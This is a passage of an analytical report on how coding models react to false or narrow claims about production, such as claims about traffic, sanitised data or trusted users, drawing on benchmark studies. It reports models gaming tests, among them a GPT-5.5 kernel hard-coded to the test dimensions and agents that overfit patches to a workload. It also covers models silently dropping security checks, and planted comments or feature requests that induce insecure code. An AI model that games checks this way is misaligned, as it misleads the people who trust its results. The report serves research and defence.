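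The instruction made GPT-4.1's answers 1.87 times as long as its answers to the original problems, and GPT-4.1-mini's 2.42 times as long. It may also have made the models object more readily in general, which could account for part of the improvement. Li and colleagues don't report how often the same instruction produced complaints about sound problems.

Only some of the insertions resemble production claims. One is a comment that calls a sorting step redundant because the elements are "already in order". Another describes a branch as protection against unexpected input that never occurs. A developer could say either about a live system, and a model that believed the second might delete a guard. Many of the other insertions couldn't be refuted with production data, because they concern the code itself, such as a comment that the function always returns the same value, or general knowledge,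 such as a hint that gives the wrong running time for binary search.

FPBench's deletions resemble false production claims less than its insertions do. When a request is missing a constant, the model can notice the gap, or at least run into it when writing the code. A claim such as "The percentage is always 0 to 100" instead makes the request look more complete. Deletions make up two thirds of FPBench and measure how models handle missing information, so the columns for insertions are the ones to compare with production claims.

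Even the task in those columns is easier in one respect than judging a user's claim about customers' orders. Most of the misleading comments sit right beside the code that contradicts them, so the model only has to read both, whereas it has nothing to compare the user's claim with. It could still say that its code depends on the claim and ask whether the user is sure, but FPBench doesn't test for that.

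A model can also fail to report a fault and still write correct code. For example, it could silently ignore the comment about the redundant sorting step and keep the step, and FPBench would count this as a failure to notice. Li and colleagues left out pass rates because code can pass its tests while violating what the user wanted. He and colleagues measured pass rates but not reporting, so neither experiment shows how often a model notices a false claim and relies on it anyway.

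### Traffic and lost updates

A claim about low traffic can lead to the error from the last-coupon example, where two requests read the same count before either changes it. Programmers call this a *lost update*, because the second write erases the effect of the first. Suppose the web shop keeps a count of its remaining mugs, and the developer says that the shop gets about 100 requests a day. A model could reasonably decide that two orders will never collide and write this:

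```python
remaining = read_stock("mug")
# about 20 milliseconds pass while the order is processed
write_stock("mug", remaining - 1)
```

Two orders that arrive five milliseconds apart would then lower the count by only one.

How often this happens depends on the traffic. Let λ be the average number of requests per second and w the time between reading and writing, here 0.02 seconds. Assume that all requests are orders for mugs and that they arrive at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate. The chance that another request follows within the window is then

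1 − e^(−λw)

When λw is small, this is almost exactly λw. At 100 requests a day, λ is 100 ÷ 86,400, and the chance is about 1 in 43,200. The shop receives 43,200 requests in 432 days, so it can expect one overlap about every 430 days, which many shops would accept.

At 50 requests a second, λw is exactly 1, so about 63% of requests (1 − 1/e) are followed by another within 20 milliseconds. The stock count becomes useless at this rate. After each drop in the count, the next request arrives 20 milliseconds later on average and takes another 20 to write its result. Other requests that read the count in the meantime write the same value. The count therefore falls once every 40 milliseconds on average, or 25 times a second, while the shop sells 50 mugs a second.

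| Traffic | Expected overlaps |
|---|---|
| 100 requests a day | One in 432 days |
| 1,000 requests a day | One in 4.3 days |
| 10,000 requests a day | 23 a day |
| 50 requests a second | 2.7 million a day |

At the lower rates, overlaps grow with the square of the traffic, because ten times as many requests each have ten times as many chances to collide. An outdated claim about traffic is therefore more dangerous than it looks, since a shop whose traffic grows tenfold gets a hundred times as many lost updates from the same code. Spreading the orders over many products reduces the overlaps but doesn't eliminate them. With 50 requests a second spread evenly over 1,000 products, each with its own count, about 4,300 overlaps would still occur each day.

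The figure of 430 days also assumes that customers arrive independently of each other, which they often don't. A shop might announce a sale by email for noon and receive its 100 requests within the following minute. During that minute λ is 1.67 per second, about 3.3% of requests have another one inside the window, and the shop can expect roughly three overlaps that day. The developer's count of 100 requests is still correct, but it doesn't show how far apart they arrive. A browser that automatically sends a request twice has the same effect on a smaller scale, and an attacker who wants two discounts from one coupon can send both requests at the same instant.

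A safe version is hardly longer:

```sql
UPDATE stock SET remaining = remaining - 1
WHERE item = 'mug' AND remaining > 0;
```

In an ordinary database with row locking, a second order for the same mug waits until the first finishes this step, so it can't change the count between the first order's read and write. The condition at the end also stops the count from going below zero, but the program still has to check whether the update changed anything before it confirms the order. Even a reliable claim of low traffic would save the developer almost no work here.

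*CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well models write code for simultaneous requests when the prompt openly asks for it. The study gave 23 models 115 problems that required *concurrent* Java programs, in which several threads run at overlapping times. It checked the programs with Java PathFinder, which systematically tries the different orders in which the threads could take turns, up to a limit, while an ordinary test covers only the order that happens to occur.

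GPT-5 got 77.39% of its first attempts correct, compared with 67.83% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 66.09% for Gemini 3 Pro. The tool found *race conditions*, where several threads access the same data without synchronisation, in six of GPT-5's programs, and *deadlocks*, where threads wait for each other forever, in two more. The pass rates are probably slightly too high, because when the researchers inspected 115 of the programs that had passed, they confirmed 106 as correct.

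Every CONCUR prompt told the model to expect several threads, so the results are a baseline for models that have been warned about concurrency. Huang and colleagues didn't test prompts that understate that risk. Neither did He and colleagues, whose claims concerned only inputs, or Li and colleagues, who inserted comments and hints about code. None of these experiments measured how often a model leaves out a lock because a user says "we get about 100 requests a day".

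### Code fitted to a supplied workload

Developers also describe production by giving the model a sample of the work their program does. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SWE-FFICIENCY* with 498 tasks from nine widely used Python libraries for scientific computing and data analysis. In each task, an agent received a library's whole codebase and a slow workload, a short script that uses the library. It had to make the script run faster without breaking the library's existing tests. Experts had already solved each task in real life, and the best of 15 models, Claude 4.5 Opus, achieved 0.225 times their speedup.

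Ma and colleagues found that some agents made the library faster by fitting it to the sample workload. The agents' patches hard-coded the workload's array shapes, data types or index structure. Such a patch can be very fast on the sample but lose its advantage, or fail, on slightly different data. In one extreme case, an agent took a function that applies a calculation to each group of rows in a table and made it return the table unchanged. The timing script still ran, but the change broke other programs that called the function. The experts instead looked for speedups that applied to any input of the same general kind.

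The workload in these tasks is not a false claim, because nobody told the agents that all future data would look like it, and the instruction to keep the tests passing implied that the code had to handle other inputs. But like code that relies on a production claim, the patches mistakenly treat a narrow description of the inputs as the full range. Ma and colleagues describe this pattern from examples and don't count how often it occurred. They report that between 9% and 45% of patches, depending on the model, broke existing tests, but that figure includes all kinds of bugs.

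*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides more precise evidence from newer models. In May 2026, it tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on writing *kernels*, programs that carry out a calculation in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). The kernels had to beat the standard versions in PyTorch, a popular machine learning library. The prompt included the code that generates the test data, so a model could see the exact dimensions of the input and often the range of its values, which was 0 to 1 for many problems.

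One problem was to implement ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones, so it doesn't change data without negative numbers. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returns the input unchanged if it measures 4,096 by 393,216, the dimensions of the test, and otherwise runs a normal ReLU. The kernel passed the standard correctness check and appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch.

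The check in this code doesn't make the shortcut safe, because it tests the dimensions and the shortcut depends on the signs of the numbers. Checking the signs would mean reading all 1.6 billion numbers, which would use up most of the time the shortcut saves. The code still looks careful at first, because it has a check, a fast path and a general path to fall back on.

Zhang and colleagues caught this kernel by repeating the correctness check with the same dimensions but with the data values multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. On 35 of the 250 problems (14%), at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed with the original data and failed with some altered version. Of these 35 problems, 26 were among the 100 simplest, which involve a single operation. Some of the failures were numerical mistakes rather than deliberate shortcuts. For example, GPT-5.5 used a formula for the spread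 of the data that loses accuracy when the values are larger or much smaller than in the original test. So 14% is closer to an upper limit on the share of problems with deliberate shortcuts than to an estimate of it.

The researchers then had two language models review the 453 kernels that had passed all the altered tests and still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six. The researchers judged that two were legitimate and four used improper shortcuts. For those four problems, they removed the test inputs and the configuration from the prompt and generated new kernels, none of which contained the old shortcut.

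This suggests that the details in the prompt encouraged the shortcuts, as one would expect if models use statements about inputs to decide what work to skip. But the evidence covers only four problems, and Zhang and colleagues report no matching rerun with the details left in, so a fresh attempt might have avoided the shortcut even with the details included.

The four cases also differ in importance. In one, GPT-5.5 wrote code that multiplies a long row of numbers and stops once the running product is exactly zero. This is correct for finite numbers, because every later product is also zero. The result is wrong only if an infinite or invalid value comes later in the row.

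Another of the four more closely resembles a false guarantee about data. Gemini 3 Flash had to write code that sorts data into 32 clusters and then rescales the combined result to a standard length. It replaced the final rescaling with a fixed factor of 1/√32, which is correct as long as every cluster receives some data. Random test data always met that condition. A developer's real data might leave a cluster empty, and the code would then return incorrectly scaled numbers without an error message.

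In both the ReLU and the cluster case, the prompt gave accurate information about the test inputs. The task also rewarded speed above everything else, which gave the models more incentive to skip work than they would have when writing a discount function. The results show that frontier models of 2026 sometimes omit code because of a fact about the inputs, but not how often they would do so because of a false statement in an ordinary request.

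Zhang and colleagues never varied the dimensions, because GPU programmers legitimately build them into their code. In one of the two kernels they cleared, GPT-5.5 had written a loop that always covers 64 channels, the number in the problem. The fixed limit let the compiler lay out the whole loop in advance, and the kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Developers choose the number of channels when they design the network, so they can vouch for it. But if someone later enlarged the network to 65 channels, the loop would silently skip the last one. Comparing the number of channels with 64 before the kernel starts would be enough to catch the error.

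## How ordinary-looking context leads models to drop security checks

Suppose the web shop lets customers download their invoices. The server receives a file name from the customer's browser, adds it to the name of the invoice folder and returns the file:

```python
def read_invoice(name):
    with open("/shop/invoices/" + name) as f:
        return f.read()
```

This works for every invoice. But ".." in a file path means the folder one level up, so a visitor who sends `../customers.csv` gets the shop's customer list. Programmers call this weakness *path traversal*. *SecPI* (2026), a study of training models to write secure code, includes a model-written C program that joins a folder name and a file name, then reads the file without checking that the resulting path is inside the folder.

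A missing security check is harder to notice than a wrong answer, which can show up in ordinary use. If a developer wrongly says that a list is sorted, the first unsorted list may expose the error. The invoice function, however, gives every honest customer the right file, so it passes ordinary tests and fails only on hostile input, which a tester has to think of first. In an early example from *How Secure is Code Generated by ChatGPT?* (2023), ChatGPT recognised the vulnerability in its own program when asked about a malicious input, but only a user who already knew of the risk would have asked.

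A developer who says "the file names come from our own menu" gives a model a reason to leave out the security check on those names. But most experiments on dropped protections change something in the request other than this kind of claim, so it matters exactly what each one changed.

### Extra requirements

*Usability as a Weapon* reports the largest effects. Its 75 programming tasks cover 25 types of weakness, and each task has functional and security tests. Four models attempted the tasks, and the experiment continued only with tasks that a model had first solved correctly and securely. A *security regression* occurred when that model, given a longer version of the request, dropped a protection it had included in its original solution.

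A second model wrote the additions, which were of three kinds:

- Added features give the program something more to do, such as partial matching in a search. A secure way to provide the feature must exist.
- Implementation constraints leave the program's job alone but ask for, say, simpler code or a faster response. They may not tell the model to weaken a protection.
- Explicit trade-offs put usability ahead of the protection, so that no program can fully satisfy both.

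An addition succeeded if the new program still did its original job but failed a security check that the first program had passed.

| Model | Secure at first | Lost with added features | Lost with constraints | Lost with trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat | 49 of 75 | 85.7% | 61.2% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 54 of 75 | 85.2% | 57.4% | 98.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 of 75 | 83.3% | 61.1% | 97.2% |
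| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 of 75 | 81.8% | 56.4% | 94.4% |

One task asks for a program that finds a student's record in an XML file (a text format that labels each piece of data) by username and name. For the original task, Gemini used the safe method, a parameterised query, as with the customer database earlier. The researchers then tried one addition of each kind: a partial-matching option, a demand for minimal complexity, and a way for expert users to write their own search conditions. Each time, Gemini pasted the two values straight into the query, so a hostile value could change what the query looked for. With the partial-matching option, it did this even in the branch for exact matches, which the new feature did not require it to change.

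The percentages in the table describe what a persistent attacker could achieve, because the procedure had up to three rounds to find an addition that worked. Across the four models, added features succeeded 51.3% of the time in the first round and 83.6% by the last. Constraints rose 19.5 points from about 38% in the first round. Trade-offs already succeeded 83.1% of the time in the first round.

Additions that worked on one model often failed on another. On 33 tasks that all four models had first solved securely, constraints that had worked on DeepSeek succeeded on the others only 5 to 16% of the time. I expect ordinary requests to come closer to these lower figures, because a developer who asks for simple code hasn't tuned the request to any model. However, the 33 tasks may also be easier to solve securely than the rest.

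The experiment also had no control condition. It kept only tasks with a secure first answer, so some of the regressions might have followed any change to the text, even a harmless one. The near-perfect rates for trade-offs are less surprising than they look, because those additions ask for something that the protection prevents. These rates show that the models seldom refused or kept the protection anyway.

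The figures for added features and constraints are stronger evidence. The researchers checked 30 successful additions of each kind by hand, and 59 of the 60 met the definitions. The exception required an old encryption method that the security test prohibited. So in nearly all of these cases, the models could have written secure code but didn't.

Ordinary security tests also missed many of the regressions. Besides the benchmark's own tests, the experiment used hostile inputs that a model wrote after comparing the secure program with the weakened one. The benchmark's tests missed 60 of the 163 regressions from added features, 63 of the 113 from constraints, and 17 of the 183 from trade-offs, all of which the tailored inputs caught. The tests missed fewer of the trade-off regressions because the resulting holes were usually obvious.

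### Which protections survive

Input validation, which the discount and invoice functions lack, was the protection most likely to be dropped. Added features led models to drop it in 17 of 18 cases, and constraints did so in 15 of 18. Protection against injection, where hostile text changes a command or query, was dropped in 34 of 52 cases with added features and 25 of 52 with constraints.

Results differed widely even among injection weaknesses. The four models protected queries to a data store in 11 of 12 first attempts. Added features removed none of those protections, and constraints removed one. With XML queries, only 4 of 12 first attempts were secure, and each kind of addition removed all four protections. The samples are tiny, but a plausible reason is that the safe way to query a database appears so often in training data that models write it by default. If production claims work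 similarly, "the names were cleaned upstream" would be less likely to remove protections from a program that uses a database than from one that searches an XML file.

A general reminder about security did little. When the researchers added a sentence asking Gemini to make the code secure and free of vulnerabilities, the success rate fell from 81.8% to 76.4% for added features and from 56.4% to 43.6% for constraints. It rose slightly for trade-offs, from 94.4% to 96.4%.

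### From requirements to production claims

Most of these additions are requirements, but some contain statements about production. The constraint in the XML example describes an industrial site where auditors certify every line of code by hand, and then requires minimal complexity. The trade-off describes the people who will write their own search conditions as internal analysts with special credentials, which is close to a claim that the users are trusted. But in both cases the requirement alone could explain the result, and the experiment did not test either statement without its requirement.

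A model that is able to write a protection can include it in one answer and omit it in response to a slightly longer request that never asks for its removal. Security is usually an unstated goal, as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes, so leaving out the protection doesn't contradict anything in the longer request.

A false production claim could have a stronger effect than a requirement such as simplicity, because it suggests that the protection is unnecessary. It could also have a weaker effect, because a requirement for simplicity favors shorter code, while a claim such as "the names are already clean" doesn't include a request to change anything. I suspect the claim has a weaker effect on protections that models write routinely and a stronger one on those that take more work, such as permission checks, but no experiment has compared the claim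 with the requirement.

### Unclear and contradictory requests

A request can also lead to insecure code just by being badly written. For *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) wrote four versions of each of 165 Python tasks, ranging in clarity from an expert engineer's specification to a novice's request that leaves out technical details and sometimes contradicts itself. No version includes security advice or suggests an insecure method. The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and counted flaws only in programs that did what the task required.

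| Type of weakness | Clearest | Second | Third | Least clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.6% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 49.8% |
| Handling of errors and exceptional conditions | 23.1% | 26.9% | 32.7% | 58.6% |
| Protection mechanisms, such as encryption | 31.9% | 32.4% | 35.5% | 38.0% |
| Injection | 31.3% | 32.6% | 27.1% | 30.8% |
| Calculation | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 4.4% |

Access-control flaws more than tripled, while injection flaws showed no steady trend. The reason may be that a model can pass values to a query safely without any information about the users, but a permission check depends on who may do what, which a vague request often leaves out.

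Error-handling flaws may have risen partly because the clearer versions asked for more careful code. Wang and colleagues define the third level as one that omits details such as parameter validation and error handling, which implies that the clearer versions contained some. The least clear version combines missing information with contradictions, so we can't tell from its results which did more harm.

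These percentages don't apply directly to false production claims because vague requests, like FPBench's deletions, mainly leave information out. A false claim such as "Only our staff can open this page" gives the model wrong information about who has access, which a vague request leaves unspecified. If permission checks depend this much on what a model learns about the users, false information about them could plausibly matter too.

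In *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on three kinds of difficult request. The models wrote vulnerable code 66% of the time when requests were vague, and 52% of the time when requests put functionality in conflict with good security practice. The 52% isn't directly comparable with the near-perfect success of trade-offs in *Usability as a Weapon*. It covers all the conflict tasks, with wording that nobody had tuned to a model, while the trade-offs had several attempts at tasks chosen because the first answer was secure. The vague and conflicting requests also described different tasks, which may explain part of the gap between 66% and 52%.

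The same experiment also shows why control conditions matter. When the researchers added security guidance to the conflict requests, up to 19% of the outputs went from secure to vulnerable. Some of these changes were probably chance, because the models' answers varied randomly between runs. More outputs improved than got worse, but an experiment that counted only the outputs that got worse would have made the guidance look harmful.

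### Threats, praise and favours

The tone of a request seems to matter much less. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put one of eight social framings before each task, including flattery, an appeal to friendship and two versions of a threat. A ninth, neutral version had no framing. Five open models wrote more than 123,000 programs for LiveCodeBench, the coding problems He and colleagues also used, and nearly 57,000 changes for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in existing software.

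On LiveCodeBench, the threats lowered the share of correct programs and raised the number of low-severity security warnings from Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for risky patterns. Both effects were small but statistically significant. On SWE-bench Verified, the framings had no significant effect on correctness or security. The choice of model affected the results far more than the framings did.

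Deaconu and colleagues had little chance of finding many lost protections on LiveCodeBench, because a puzzle such as splitting a string into dictionary words doesn't involve a login page or customer database that needs protecting. Medium- and high-severity warnings were too rare to compare. The result on real bugs is more relevant, but it covers only patches that passed their tests, and a non-significant difference doesn't rule out a small effect.

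These findings are compatible with the large effects of extra requirements. An added feature changes what the code must do, so the model writes a different program and has another opportunity to leave something out, whereas a threat or a compliment contains no information about the program. The measurements also differ, since Bandit looks for a fixed list of patterns, while the security tests in *Usability as a Weapon* target the one protection that a model had previously included. Production claims, like added requirements, carry information about the program, so the weak results for tone offer little reassurance about them.

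### Guidance in the surrounding code

Coding assistants also read text that the developer didn't write, such as comments in shared files or snippets from a forum. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They gave each model 700 unfinished web functions, each with a comment describing an insecure way to complete it. Automatic detectors found a weakness of at least medium severity in 77.4 to 92.3% of the completed functions, depending on the model. On 700 ordinary coding tasks with harmless instructions, the rate was 1.7 to 5.1%.

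The comments can't explain the whole difference, because every function in the first set passed user input to a sensitive operation, while most of the ordinary tasks offered little opportunity for a security flaw. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading the ratio as the effect of the comment alone. A cleaner comparison would keep the task the same and change only the context. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) does this, using security code from an unrelated project as a placebo.

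The prompt also included an instruction to complete every part marked with a to-do comment, so a model that followed the comment was also obeying the user. This makes the experiment a better test of whether small models will write insecure code on instruction than of whether they can tell a developer's wishes from a stranger's. Training to follow instructions made little difference, with instruction-tuned models averaging 84.5% and the others 86.5%.

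Larger models may have a similar weakness, but the evidence is a single example. In July 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request for code that would let user input set administrator attributes, but wrote it when the same goal appeared as a to-do comment in an unfinished program.

### Why the source of a statement matters

Only the developer has the authority to decide what a program should do, but a model receives the developer's words in the same prompt as text from other people, such as the writer of a forum snippet. Unless the assistant marks where each passage came from, the model has to infer which ones to obey. Munir and colleagues argue that it should follow only the developer's instructions and treat outside text as information.

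That rule works for a comment such as "build the query by joining the strings", which is an instruction, but it gives less protection against "callers have already validated this value", which is information. A model could follow the rule by treating the second comment as information, and still leave out the check because it treats that information as true.

It helps to ask who wrote a claim about production and how that person could know. A stranger who posted the function on a forum was describing a different program, and the comment became false when someone copied it into the shop's code. An attacker could also write a false comment deliberately, and a reviewer would probably find it less suspicious than an instruction to write insecure code.

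The attack in *Usability as a Weapon* assumes that an outsider submits a feature request to a project's public issue tracker and a developer passes it on to a model. The model then receives the outsider's words from someone it has good reason to trust. If the outsider had included a false statement about who can reach the service, the developer would have appeared to vouch for it.

### "Already sanitised", "trusted users" and "internal only"

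No published experiment appears to have directly tested how often models drop a security check because a developer says the data is already sanitised, all users are trusted or the service is internal only. The closest work uses other ways to vary the information a model has about a program's surroundings.

Ma, Ma and colleagues include requests that omit facts about the environment, such as one for a file upload service that doesn't specify whether the service will be public, internal or restricted to trusted users. In the improved versions, the researchers added security constraints and explicit assumptions about the environment. This tests missing and helpful context, but not a false assurance that the service is internal.

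CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) comes closer to the subject of this report, because it changes a statement about who or what the code is for. The security company gave DeepSeek-R1 and other models 50 coding tasks, combined each task with 121 descriptions of the customer, and ran each combination five times. Without such a description, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%, or 68 of 250 answers.

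CrowdStrike picked that figure from 121 combinations, so it probably overstates the effect somewhat, but several politically sensitive descriptions produced statistically significant increases. The descriptions had no bearing on which protections the code needed. If anything, an industrial control system calls for more care. The experiment shows that a remark about where code will run can change its security, but the reason seems to have more to do with politics than with a reasoned decision to omit a check. None of the 121 descriptions said that the data was clean, the users were trusted or the system was internal.

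A direct test would also have to settle what each claim means, because whether data is "sanitised" depends on where it is going. *BaxBench* (2025), a benchmark for the server side of web applications, separately defines failures to neutralise input in operating-system commands, web pages and database queries. Suppose the shop's import program makes text safe for web pages by replacing characters such as < and >. The text "invoice; shutdown" contains none of these characters, so it passes through unchanged. If another program pastes it into a command line, the text after the semicolon can run as a second command. The developer's claim that the data was sanitised would then be true only for the web page.

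Claims about who can reach a service or page can mislead in a similar way. Even if an internal service is unreachable from the internet, an attacker can sometimes get a public server to send it a request (*server-side request forgery*). A malicious website can also make an employee's browser send a request to a page meant for trusted staff (*cross-site request forgery*). In *Usability as a Weapon*, the models first protected against server-side request forgery in 10 of 12 cases and cross-site request forgery in 9 of 12, but all of those protections were gone after features were added.

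A false claim may lead models to drop few permission checks, because they often leave them out already. The models included the necessary check in only 3 of 12 first attempts at the tasks on missing authorisation. An experiment that only counted missing checks after an "internal only" claim would overstate the claim's effect, since many of those checks would have been missing without it.

Reviewers' assumptions also affect how many flaws are counted. In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025), reviewers assumed that an attacker could reach any function they inspected, and kept a reported flaw only if they saw no adequate validation within the function. This rule is sensible when the callers are unknown, but it counts a harmless omission as a flaw if the caller does validate the data. A test using the claim that data is "already sanitised" would therefore need a surrounding program in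 which that claim is definitely false.

Developers consider how a model's code will be used when they judge its security. In *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development* (2025), an interview study, thirteen participants considered such code secure enough for their purposes, mainly because they weren't using it in production or for critical applications. Models sometimes assume, without being told, that their code won't be used in production. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes a model that left a security hole in its program and added the comment "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!"

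## Why models accept claims they cannot check

A lack of security knowledge is a poor general explanation for missing guards. The model that labelled its own program "HIGHLY insecure" had the information it needed to write a safer one, and the models in *Usability as a Weapon* dropped protections they had already written correctly.

Four other explanations are plausible. The developer states what the code should do but doesn't mention security. Having a task to finish makes models less likely to object to a false statement. Training on contest problems may teach them that stated limits always hold. And a model often has no information that would show the claim is false. Several of these could apply to the same request, but they imply different remedies, so the strength of the evidence for each one matters.

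### Stated goals and unstated ones

A developer who asks for a discount function says what it should compute but rarely adds that it should withstand hostile input. *Usability as a Weapon* hypothesises that models learn secure habits mainly as patterns in their training code, while later training and prompts emphasise what users can see, such as features, speed and simplicity. Under this hypothesis, when the two conflict, the model satisfies the visible goal and drops the protection. The researchers call this a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a stand-in for what people want without giving them what they want.

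The results for cryptography fit the hypothesis best. The models handled encryption and related tools safely in 56 of 60 first attempts, the highest share for any group of weaknesses. But they lost the protection in 89% of cases after the researchers added features, and in every case when an explicit trade-off put usability first.

But the researchers inferred from the models' behaviour alone that training was a cause, without comparing models trained in different ways. If the main problem were that nobody had mentioned security, mentioning it should help a lot, but adding a sentence that asked Gemini for secure code barely helped. That request may have been too vague to outweigh a specific requirement. A better test would keep the false claim and state the property that matters, such as "no order may ever have a negative total". If models still left out the range check, the failure to mention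 security couldn't be the reason.

The hypothesis also fits production claims less well than extra requirements. A claim such as "The website checks the percentage" adds no competing goal. The hypothesis also can't explain the wrong answers that He and colleagues measured. Their hidden tests checked whether a function returned the right result, which is the stated goal of almost every coding request, yet pass rates still fell.

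### When a task suppresses correction

Models usually correct a false statement when someone presents it on its own. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the same statement is part of a task. They used a model to write 300 false premises and reviewed each one by hand. The premises cover 21 domains, from agriculture to law, and seven types of error, including wrong dates, invented events and achievements credited to the wrong person.

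Chen and colleagues tested models on false premises, such as the claim that Tesla launched its Model S in 2008, four years too early. They first asked each model only to describe the car's features at that launch. They then put the same request inside a task with a background (a literature review), an output format (LaTeX, in formal prose) and an instruction to stick to what the user had outlined. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the date in the first case but wrote an academic paragraph about the car's 2008 debut in the second. They call this *correction suppression*.

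| Model | Corrected the bare premise | Of those, accepted within a task at least once | Accepted without hedging, all task elements combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 47.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 46.0% | not tested |
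| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 19.3% | 4.3% |

The study's headline figures, in the third column, overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because a premise counted as suppressed if the model went along with it in any of up to ten differently worded tasks. The last column comes from a separate test that doesn't appear to pool attempts in this way, so it is probably the better guide to a single request. In that test, the problem is still common in four of the models and rare in two.

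Chen and colleagues also added the elements of a task one at a time. Averaged over six models, a mild instruction to stick to the task raised the rate of unhedged acceptance by 10.1 percentage points, a length limit raised it by 8.9, and the background raised it by only 0.4. Four models accepted 17% of the premises on average without a length limit, 27% with a limit of 50 words, and 28% with a limit of 3,000, so a lack of room to object doesn't seem to explain the limit's effect.

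Another series of prompts made the instructions more explicit step by step. At the step that told the model there was no need to verify the basics, GPT-5.1's acceptance rate rose from 18% to 61% and Gemini's from 29% to 84%, while Grok's and DeepSeek's rose by less than ten percentage points. The example prompts also differ in other wording, so the phrase may not explain all of the increase. It closely resembles the permission to rely on the limit "without checking" that He and colleagues attached to their claim about input size.

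### Did the model register the error?

In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen and colleagues took 134 false premises that Qwen3.5-9B had corrected when they were presented alone but accepted within a task, and compared the model's internal activity in the two cases. The activity at the words of the false claim was almost identical. Those words were also about equally improbable to the model in both cases, with a correlation of 0.96. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model registers the error either way, and that the task changes only which kind of response it gives.

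This evidence is weaker than it looks because a model of this kind processes text from left to right, so nothing after the claim can change how the model processes the claim itself. In the printed examples, the format and the instruction to stick to the task, which had the most effect, come after the claim. This setup should therefore produce near-identical activity even if the model had registered no error. Comparing false claims with true ones in the same position would be more informative.

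An intervention provides better evidence that the knowledge was still available to the model during the task, at least in many cases. The researchers used 30 separate pairs to compute the average difference in the model's activity between corrected and accepted premises. When they added that pattern to the model's activity while it answered, it corrected or at least questioned 58% of the 134 premises. In a trial with 20 premises, the rate was 50% with the computed pattern and 10% with a random one. When the model was simply instructed to look for factual errors, the rate was 20.5%.

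### From false dates to false production claims

Every premise in this benchmark contradicts something on the public record, but a model has no such record of one shop's orders. It may still know a general fact that makes the developer's claim doubtful, for example that visitors can bypass a form in their browser. Suppression could explain why a model that would point this out in conversation doesn't mention it while writing the discount function. Li and colleagues found a gap between the faults that models reported unprompted and those they reported when told to check, which fits this explanation too.

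An instruction such as "code only, no explanations" explains missing warnings better than missing guards. It leaves the model nowhere to put a warning, but the model could still include the two-line range check, because that is code. Chen and colleagues call an answer that silently repairs a false premise a "weak correction", and a guard is the programming equivalent.

A simple test for suppression is to ask the model in one conversation whether the server could receive a discount of 150% even though the web form checks it, and to ask for the function in another. If the model gets the question wrong, it lacks the knowledge, so the task has no correction to suppress.

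### The difference from sycophancy

*Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user under social pressure, can produce the same unsafe function for a different reason. Suppose the developer writes, "I've run this shop for twenty years and I'm certain nobody can get around the form." A sycophantic model gives in because contradicting the developer would be unwelcome. In correction suppression, the developer mentions the form only in passing while asking for a function, and the model writes the function without facing a stated view that it would have to oppose.

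The experiment with separate task elements gives some support for treating these as two failures. The background sentences had almost no effect, even though they included claims of status and expertise, such as "I teach this subject at university", which ought to matter if deference to the user were the cause. The small effects of flattery and threats in the coding experiment by Deaconu and colleagues also support this distinction.

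Sycophancy and suppression also call for different tests. A researcher would test for sycophancy by varying how confident or insistent the developer sounds, and for suppression by keeping that tone the same and varying the instructions about format, length and scope. Some real messages combine pressure with restrictive instructions, as when a senior engineer insists that a claim is true and asks for only the code.

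### Contest problems with limits that always hold

Programming contests are a convenient source of training problems because a computer can score the answers. They also state input limits that contestants are supposed to rely on. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on how the running time of code grows with its input, explains how organisers choose these limits together with a time limit. If a list has at most 300,000 items and the program has one second, comparing every pair takes too long, but a method whose work grows as n log n finishes well within the time. Contestants can therefore work out from the limits which method to use.

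The test inputs also stay within the stated limits. In *CodeContests+* (2025), a program called a validator checks each test input against all the constraints in the problem. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), which produces tests for *reinforcement learning* (training that rewards a model for high-scoring answers), also filters out inputs that break the stated constraints. In the notation used earlier, every input in D then lies inside P, so a guard against inputs outside P can't raise a program's score and can lower it if the guard is slow. Some evaluations also exclude invalid inputs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), for example, describes removing test inputs that violate a function's preconditions.

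Enough practice of this kind might teach a model that it can safely rely on any limit stated in a prompt. This is an inference, because none of these works trained a model on such problems and then gave it a false production claim. However, in preliminary experiments for *BigO(Bench)*, some models did treat the stated limits as permanent and concluded that a program ran in constant time. Some also wrote code that listed or precomputed the allowed cases instead of implementing a general method. The researchers responded by stating in the prompt that inputs could grow without limit. These observations don't show where the behavior came from.

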